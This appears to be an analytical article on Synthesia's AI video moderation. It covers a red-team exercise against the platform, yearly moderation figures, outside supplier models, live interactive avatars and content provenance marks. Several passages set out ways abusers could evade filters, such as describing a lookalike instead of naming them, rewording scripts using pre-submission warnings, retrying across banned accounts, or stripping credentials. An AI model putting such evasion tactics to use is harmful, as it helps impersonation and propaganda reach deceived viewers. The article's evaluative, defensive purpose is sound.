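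Synthesia's head of security, Martin Tschammer, attended the tests and published the company's own results in a post. The testers made more than 40 attempts to create avatars, and the company blocked every attempt to copy someone without consent. They also made more than 75 attempts at harmful videos, meant to cover six categories: violence and threats, identity-based hate, illegal goods and activities, political content, banking fraud, and medical advice. One video got through, which made dubious claims about sunlight and the diagnosis of cancer.

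A check that stops all 40 impostors in a test might still let through about 7% of impostors in general. If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that all 40 fail is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰. This is about 5%, or one test in 20, when *p* is 7%, so 7% is called the one-sided 95% upper bound.

Even that is a best case, because the total of 40 attempts appears to include legitimate ones. Tschammer writes that each tester began by making an avatar of themselves, to confirm that the system accepted legitimate requests. If all 30 testers did so once, only about ten attempts used another person's face. Ten failed attempts are compatible with a success rate for impostors of up to 26%. Fortune (2025) reported that 150,000 users made avatars of themselves in a single year. If one request in a thousand came from an impostor, Synthesia would face 150 such attempts a year, far more than the test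 included.

The same method gives an upper bound of about 6% for one success in 75 scripts. The bound for any single category is much higher. If the testers divided their scripts evenly, each category had about 12, and even if all 12 political scripts were blocked, the true success rate could be as high as 22%. Some of the scripts also seem to have been easy to catch. Tschammer's examples of blocked scripts include advertisements for gambling and for OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content. Both break Synthesia's rules but hardly resemble the propaganda that had embarrassed the company.

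A propagandist can keep trying until one attempt succeeds, so even a low success rate matters. If the true rate is one in 75, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent tries is 1 − (74/75)⁵⁰, or about 49%. If it is 6%, 11 tries give about an even chance. Bans make this more expensive, because no account would survive 50 rejections. If Synthesia banned each account after five rejections (an illustrative figure), 50 tries would take ten accounts. These would cost $220 at the 2024 price of $22 a month and require ten names and ten ways to pay, which would deter a prankster but not a government.

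All these calculations assume that the attempts were random and independent, but the testers chose their scripts deliberately and could learn from each failure, so their results might overstate how often an ordinary abuser would succeed. They also had only a couple of days, whereas a real operation can keep trying for months. Synthesia knew when the test would happen, and Tschammer does not say whether the moderators could tell which accounts belonged to testers. The calculations are useful mainly as a check on the company's claim that its platform was "very resilient". The test makes it unlikely that the checks were useless, but it can't show whether they were good or excellent.

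### The report that never came out

The organisers' report on the vulnerabilities might have settled some of this, but it never appeared, according to one tester's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025). The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that people familiar with the matter told WIRED the findings were held back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment.

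The Decoder also reports that participants found 139 new ways around the safeguards, but this is a combined total for all four companies' systems, and the article does not break it down by company. Its only example that names a system concerns Meta's language model, Llama. The organisers may also have counted differently from Synthesia, which reported a single miss, since getting round one safeguard does not always produce a finished video. The total is therefore not evidence that Synthesia hid failures, but it does not confirm the company's account either.

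A year after the test, some of its organisers described it in a paper for the same conference. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) explains how they chose the testers and designed the exercise, but gives no result for Synthesia. It also argues that companies' in-house tests tend to favour the developer's own definitions of harm over those that users might choose. That criticism applies to the CAMLIS test as well. The testers were outsiders, but the six categories that Tschammer lists were Synthesia's own content policies, so a script that manipulated viewers without breaking a policy would not have counted as a failure.

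In spring 2026 the Belgian public broadcaster RTBF tested several AI video tools for a programme about online scams. Voica says that Synthesia blocked non-consensual deepfakes, political propaganda, racist content and cryptocurrency scams, while several competitors produced all of them. An outside comparison is stronger evidence than a company's test of itself, but Voica does not say how many attempts RTBF made, and a few obvious scripts would be enough to show that a competitor had no moderation.

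### Synthesia's yearly figures

Tests involve dozens of attempts, but the platform handles millions. Since 2025, Synthesia has published two editions of its annual Futuresafe report, with counts of what it blocked.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked by software | 6.56 million | 11.58 million |
| Items removed by software | 314,403 | 841,957 |
| Items removed by moderators | 138,692 | 70,272 |
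| Appeals | about 5,500 | 12,450 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 21.5% | about 31% |

Software removed 4.8% of what it checked in 2024 and 7.3% in 2025. The increase could mean that more customers broke the rules, that the software got better at detecting violations, or that it became too strict. The number of items moderators reviewed fell by around half, though Voica's post gives two totals for 2025, 382,792 and 441,086, without explaining the difference.

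Synthesia closed 787 accounts in 2025 for repeated violations, about one for every 1,160 removals. Most rejected scripts therefore probably came from customers who made a mistake and corrected it. Bans also appear to be rarer than the warning system implies.

The figures are less informative about false positives, the legitimate videos that Synthesia wrongly blocks. About 3,900 appeals succeeded in 2025, equal to 0.4% of removals, and this is a minimum because most customers never appealed. Of the appeals that were made, 31% succeeded. If the same share of all removals had been wrong, Synthesia would have made about 280,000 mistakes. That is very likely too high, since people who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal. Voica calls the 31% "the distribution we would expect" from a system that works, but does not explain why it rose from 21.5% a year earlier.

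Neither post about the reports gives the number of harmful videos that got through. Synthesia can't count the ones it missed, but it could estimate their number by having people recheck a random sample of approved videos. If they rechecked 3,000 and found nothing wrong, the company could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one approval in a thousand was a mistake. At 2025 volumes, that limit would still allow for more than 10,000 harmful videos.

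## Outside models, looser enforcement and live avatars, 2025 to 2026

Synthesia's published moderation figures cover the work of its own software and staff. By 2026, other companies were also doing some of the checking, because Synthesia had built their models into its platform. Synthesia began with an outside supplier of synthetic speech, introduced in *Announcing our partnership with ElevenLabs for text-to-speech and voice API* (2024), and later added outside models for faces and whole scenes.

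### Faces drawn by other firms' models

Customers no longer have to film anyone to get a custom avatar. In a statement of 1 April 2026, Voica said they could design an AI-generated face using another company's image model. The usual consent check, in which a person reads out a passcode, can't work for an invented face because there is no one to read it. But someone could try to make the image model draw a real person, such as a politician or a former partner, and then have that likeness speak.

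Synthesia still bans avatars of public figures, but Voica acknowledged that the company was "increasingly dependent on model-level checks" by its suppliers to stop customers from copying people without consent. Synthesia also keeps its own controls and has run red-team tests on avatar design, though Voica gave no results.

Farley explains in *Why was my AI generated asset blocked?* that Synthesia sends a customer's prompt for something like a new background or outfit to the model's supplier, which runs its own moderation before generating anything. If the supplier refuses, Synthesia may not know why and cannot overrule it. Synthesia also moderates the finished video, so it can still block something the supplier allowed.

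Farley's advice to customers with blocked prompts includes describing a person's appearance instead of naming them. This helps someone who used a famous name as shorthand for a hairstyle, but someone who wants a lookalike could use the same advice to avoid a filter that searches for names. Synthesia's moderators might recognise a film star in the finished video but are much less likely to recognise a local councillor.

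A slower way of making AI-generated faces gives Synthesia more control. Synthesia's *Synthetic Avatars* describes a process in which the customer sends a brief and discusses it on a call, and Synthesia's team then generates pictures for the customer to review. An employee therefore sees the face and hears what it is for before anyone animates it.

Other firms' models now generate moving scenes too. On 10 November, Synthesia announced in its *Product updates* (2026) that its video-making tool Syren could use Seedance, a video model from the Chinese company ByteDance, for "cinematic" videos.

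### Relaxed rules and consistent standards

In the April statement, Voica says that custom avatars follow "a more relaxed set of rules" than stock avatars, but also that moderation standards "remain consistent across Avatar types". These claims are compatible if "standards" means the list of things that no avatar may say, but they conflict on restricted subjects such as political opinion, where the same script may pass or fail depending on the avatar.

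The relaxed rules made more sense when every custom avatar was a real person who could vouch for the script. An AI-generated face involves no actor, which is a good reason to drop restrictions meant to protect actors, but it also means that no one vouches for what the avatar says. Synthesia advises customers to "avoid presenting the avatar as a real person", so an invented Dr. Chen would go against its guidance, but compliance depends mainly on the customer's honesty.

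The Acceptable Use Policy also treats plans differently. Its clause against impersonation covers only misleading content "produced by non-enterprise Service plans", and Synthesia does not explain the exception. Companies sometimes train staff with a fake message from the boss, but the policy already allows clearly labelled training and role-play, so the exception looks broader than it needs to be. Enterprise customers are still subject to separate clauses against fraud, phishing and violating a person's right to privacy or publicity.

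### Second chances for rejected videos

Synthesia has also become more forgiving of customers who break its rules. According to Voica, the company deliberately made its first automated filters strict because AI video was new and the threats were changing quickly. The filters also blocked legitimate work. Until recently, a customer whose video failed moderation could lose the whole video, including earlier versions that broke no rule. Customers can now edit a rejected video and resubmit it.

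The old penalty was probably a poor deterrent. A training department could lose weeks of editing because of one sentence about medication, while a propagandist could paste a two-minute script into a new project. If each failed resubmission still counts towards a ban, which Voica does not specify, letting customers keep their work helps honest users much more than dishonest ones.

The warnings that customers can get before submitting a script may do more to help people who want to evade the rules. According to Farley's *How does Script Remediation Guidance work in Synthesia?*, these warnings are always on for the Basic, Starter and Creator plans but off by default for enterprise accounts, so the customers Synthesia knows least get the most feedback. They can presumably reword a script many times without a rejection, because they have not yet submitted it.

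Nobody has published a measurement of this effect, but a simple example shows why it could matter. Suppose a harmful script has a 1-in-75 chance of getting through and Synthesia bans an account after five rejections. An abuser's chance of success within five attempts is 1 − (74/75)⁵, or about 6.5%. If feedback raised the chance for each attempt to 1 in 15, the total would be about 29%. The warnings would help an abuser less if they were a poor guide to the final decision, and Farley cautions that a warning doesn't mean Synthesia would reject the video. Synthesia could also look for accounts that keep rewording the same forbidden claim.

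### What Cinder adds

On 4 June 2026, Synthesia announced a partnership with Cinder as part of an effort to reduce false positives without missing more harmful videos. According to The Next Web's *Synthesia partners with Cinder to scale moderation before a frame renders* (2026), Cinder's agent gathers context about each decision by the moderation models and passes on only the cases that need human judgement. The human reviewer's decision then helps to retrain the system.

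Reviewers correct only the cases that the agent marks as uncertain, so the system would learn nothing from a harmful script that it approved with high confidence.

Cinder's classifiers support more than 100 languages, while Synthesia advertises more than 160 for its videos. The two companies may count languages differently, or Synthesia's other software may cover the rest. There are no public results for the combined system. The figures in The Next Web's article are for 2025, before the partnership, and the article notes that only future Futuresafe reports can show how well the arrangement works.

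### The 3Rs and responsibility for suppliers

Synthesia now describes its approach as "Review, Report, and React", or the 3Rs, on its ethics page, *AI you can trust. Always*. The page has no date, but it probably dates from spring 2026 or later, because it mentions a privacy certification that Voica presented as new in April 2026. Review means assessing a feature's risks before launch and again as threats change. Report means tracing content to an identity and making clear who is responsible for what. React means responding to incidents, including correcting decisions that were too strict.

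Synthesia presents the 3Rs as the way it now acts on its original commitments, and says that consent for avatars "remain[s] core". *Our AI Governance Framework* still credits consent, control and collaboration with guiding the company's decisions since 2017. But the emphasis has shifted from a promise never to make an avatar of someone without their consent to procedures for managing risk. A company can follow such procedures faithfully and still allow an avatar of someone who didn't consent.

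On its ethics page, Synthesia says that responsibility is "shared and explicit" when an outside model fails. It says it remains accountable for "enterprise outcomes" on its platform, but that some safety properties depend on the suppliers. It also promises to tell customers which outside services power which features.

The standard contract offers less protection. Under Synthesia's *Customer Terms of Service*, the company will defend a customer if a stock actor sues over the permitted use of their likeness, but not if the claim arises from a custom avatar. So if an image model produced a face that turned out to be a real person's, and that person sued the customer, this protection would not apply. A large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

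A person whose face is copied is not a party to the contract and gets no rights from it. They have to discover the video before they can complain through Synthesia's Content Integrity Policy, a process for reporting privacy and copyright problems, or go to court under general law.

### Conversations without a script

Synthesia has long argued in its governance practices that its service is easy to understand because an avatar's performance follows directly from what the customer submits. It calls itself a "passive service provider" because customers write their own scripts. This is less true of newer products. Synthesia's *Introducing Syren* describes software that makes a video from a customer's prompt and material such as a document or a YouTube link. A moderation system can still examine the video before anyone receives it.

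It can't do that with a live conversation. An interactive avatar listens to a person and answers aloud, so its next sentence does not exist until the person has finished speaking. Synthesia opened a programming interface (API) for these avatars to enterprise customers on 15 July 2026 (Synthesia, *Interactive Avatar API*). Synthesia's product page, *Bring conversations to life with Interactive Avatars*, now offers the interface to anyone with a Synthesia API key, along with a managed version that Synthesia runs entirely.

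| | Avatar video | Live avatar, managed | Live avatar, through the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the words | A script finished in advance | A language model that Synthesia runs, following the customer's instructions | The customer's own language model or agent |
| What Synthesia has before the avatar speaks | The whole script | The current reply | Audio of the current reply |
| Who can change the rules of the conversation | Nobody, once the video exists | The customer, within Synthesia's system | The customer |

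In the API version, the customer's software composes a reply, turns it into speech and sends the audio to Synthesia. Synthesia's servers animate the avatar's face to match and stream the video into the conversation. The customer can choose the language model and the voice, and Synthesia tells customers that they "keep full control of the conversation". Under the contract, an outside AI system that a customer connects this way is a matter between the customer and its supplier.

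The product page describes no check on the words before a live avatar speaks them. Synthesia could transcribe the incoming audio and stop the stream when it detects something forbidden, but this would be harder than checking a script. The software would have to decide in a fraction of a second or delay every reply, and a human moderator would have no time to step in. The software would also have to judge each sentence before hearing the next, and a fraudster could spend ten minutes on harmless conversation before mentioning an investment.

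Safeguards also depend on which language model the customer connects. A model hosted by OpenAI or Google comes with the host's own safeguards, but a customer could connect an open model that has none. The small open models that Olejnik tested produced only text, but Synthesia's API could let a similar model speak through an avatar. Because the avatar model never leaves Synthesia's servers, the company can still end a session or ban an account if it learns what is happening.

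A trial by a TechCrunch journalist in September 2026 shows how a careful customer might use the technology. According to InternetUA's *У Нью-Йорку створили інтерактивний аватар журналіста* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the trial, Synthesia photographed the journalist at its office and recorded about two minutes of speech. Over several days it made avatars that read scripts and others that could hold a conversation. The interactive avatar was meant to discuss only one article, about why venture-backed startups commit fraud more often than other startups. When the journalist asked about private life or previous jobs, the avatar returned to the article.

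InternetUA calls this a "deterministic" mode, but it limited the avatar's subject, not its exact words, so the avatar could still have misrepresented the article in the journalist's own voice. The questions InternetUA mentions were friendly, so the trial does not show how the avatar would respond to someone determined to make it misbehave. Synthesia used its own video and voice models, and InternetUA lists Cartesia, ElevenLabs, Google and OpenAI as alternative suppliers for customers. A customer who connected a different language model would have to set the conversation's limits themselves.

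Live avatars also weaken consent. The person depicted by an ordinary custom avatar can ask to read a script before the avatar performs it, but nobody can approve a live clone's sentences in advance. On 5 November 2026 Synthesia began letting customers make a live clone of themselves by talking to a virtual interviewer, and share it with anyone by link. These customers agree to the clone without knowing what strangers will lead it to say.

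The avatars may become more persuasive as well. The most advanced kind described in Synthesia's *Three levels of interactive video agents* uses a camera to track the user's posture and facial expression, and responds to them. This could improve sales training, but a fraudster would also benefit from an avatar that detects when its target is becoming suspicious.

### After the download

Synthesia's terms bar customers from exporting an avatar, but customers can export videos made with it. Once a video is exported, Synthesia relies on Content Credentials, signed data that records a file's origin in a format set by an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The signature is tied to the file's contents, so software can detect if someone alters the video or attaches its credentials to a different one.

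Removing the credentials is much easier than forging them. Fluendo's *Multimedia content authenticity and provenance* notes that social media platforms often strip this data to make files load faster. A screen recording also creates a new file without it. Synthesia forbids its customers to remove provenance marks, but that rule doesn't bind a stranger who receives the video on WhatsApp. The copy then looks like any other unsigned video, and detection software may not help. Rijo's *Explaining deepfake* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which none of three commercial detectors reliably separated fake from genuine footage.

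An invisible watermark can make credentials harder to lose. Adobe's *Download and share work online* describes a system that watermarks content and stores a digital fingerprint of it, so software can recover the credentials even from a screenshot. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls this combination "durable". Synthesia was only "exploring" such watermarks in July 2026.

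It is unclear when Synthesia's downloaded files began to carry credentials. On 29 July, Synthesia (2026) announced that viewers could see credentials in its own video player and that signed downloads would follow "later this year". An undated Synthesia help page says the credentials are already embedded in the file. Credentials in the file matter because propaganda like the House of News clips rarely stays in the player of the company whose software made it.

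Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of systems that generate video to give their output a machine-readable mark. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply fully. Synthesia has signed the EU's voluntary code on how to meet these duties, after taking part in all three rounds of drafting. In *Supporting the European Code of Practice on AI-generated content* (2026), the company welcomed the code's principle that model developers, customers and distribution platforms share responsibility for the marks, since none of them controls the whole chain.

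Synthesia's customers are responsible for telling viewers that a video is AI-generated. A business that publishes a realistic AI-generated video of what could appear to be real people or events must disclose this by the time viewers first see it. Synthesia advises that the requirement can apply even when the presenter does not depict a particular person. It provides visible labels that customers can restyle and place anywhere, but customers decide whether a video needs one. Videos made before 2 August do not need labels.

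A visible label can remain after copying strips out a video's credentials, unless somebody crops or covers it. But the people most likely to mislead viewers have the least reason to add one. The maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, gives a bank good reason to comply. A regulator would have to identify an anonymous propagandist before fining them, and if the video had lost its credentials, the regulator might not know to ask Synthesia.
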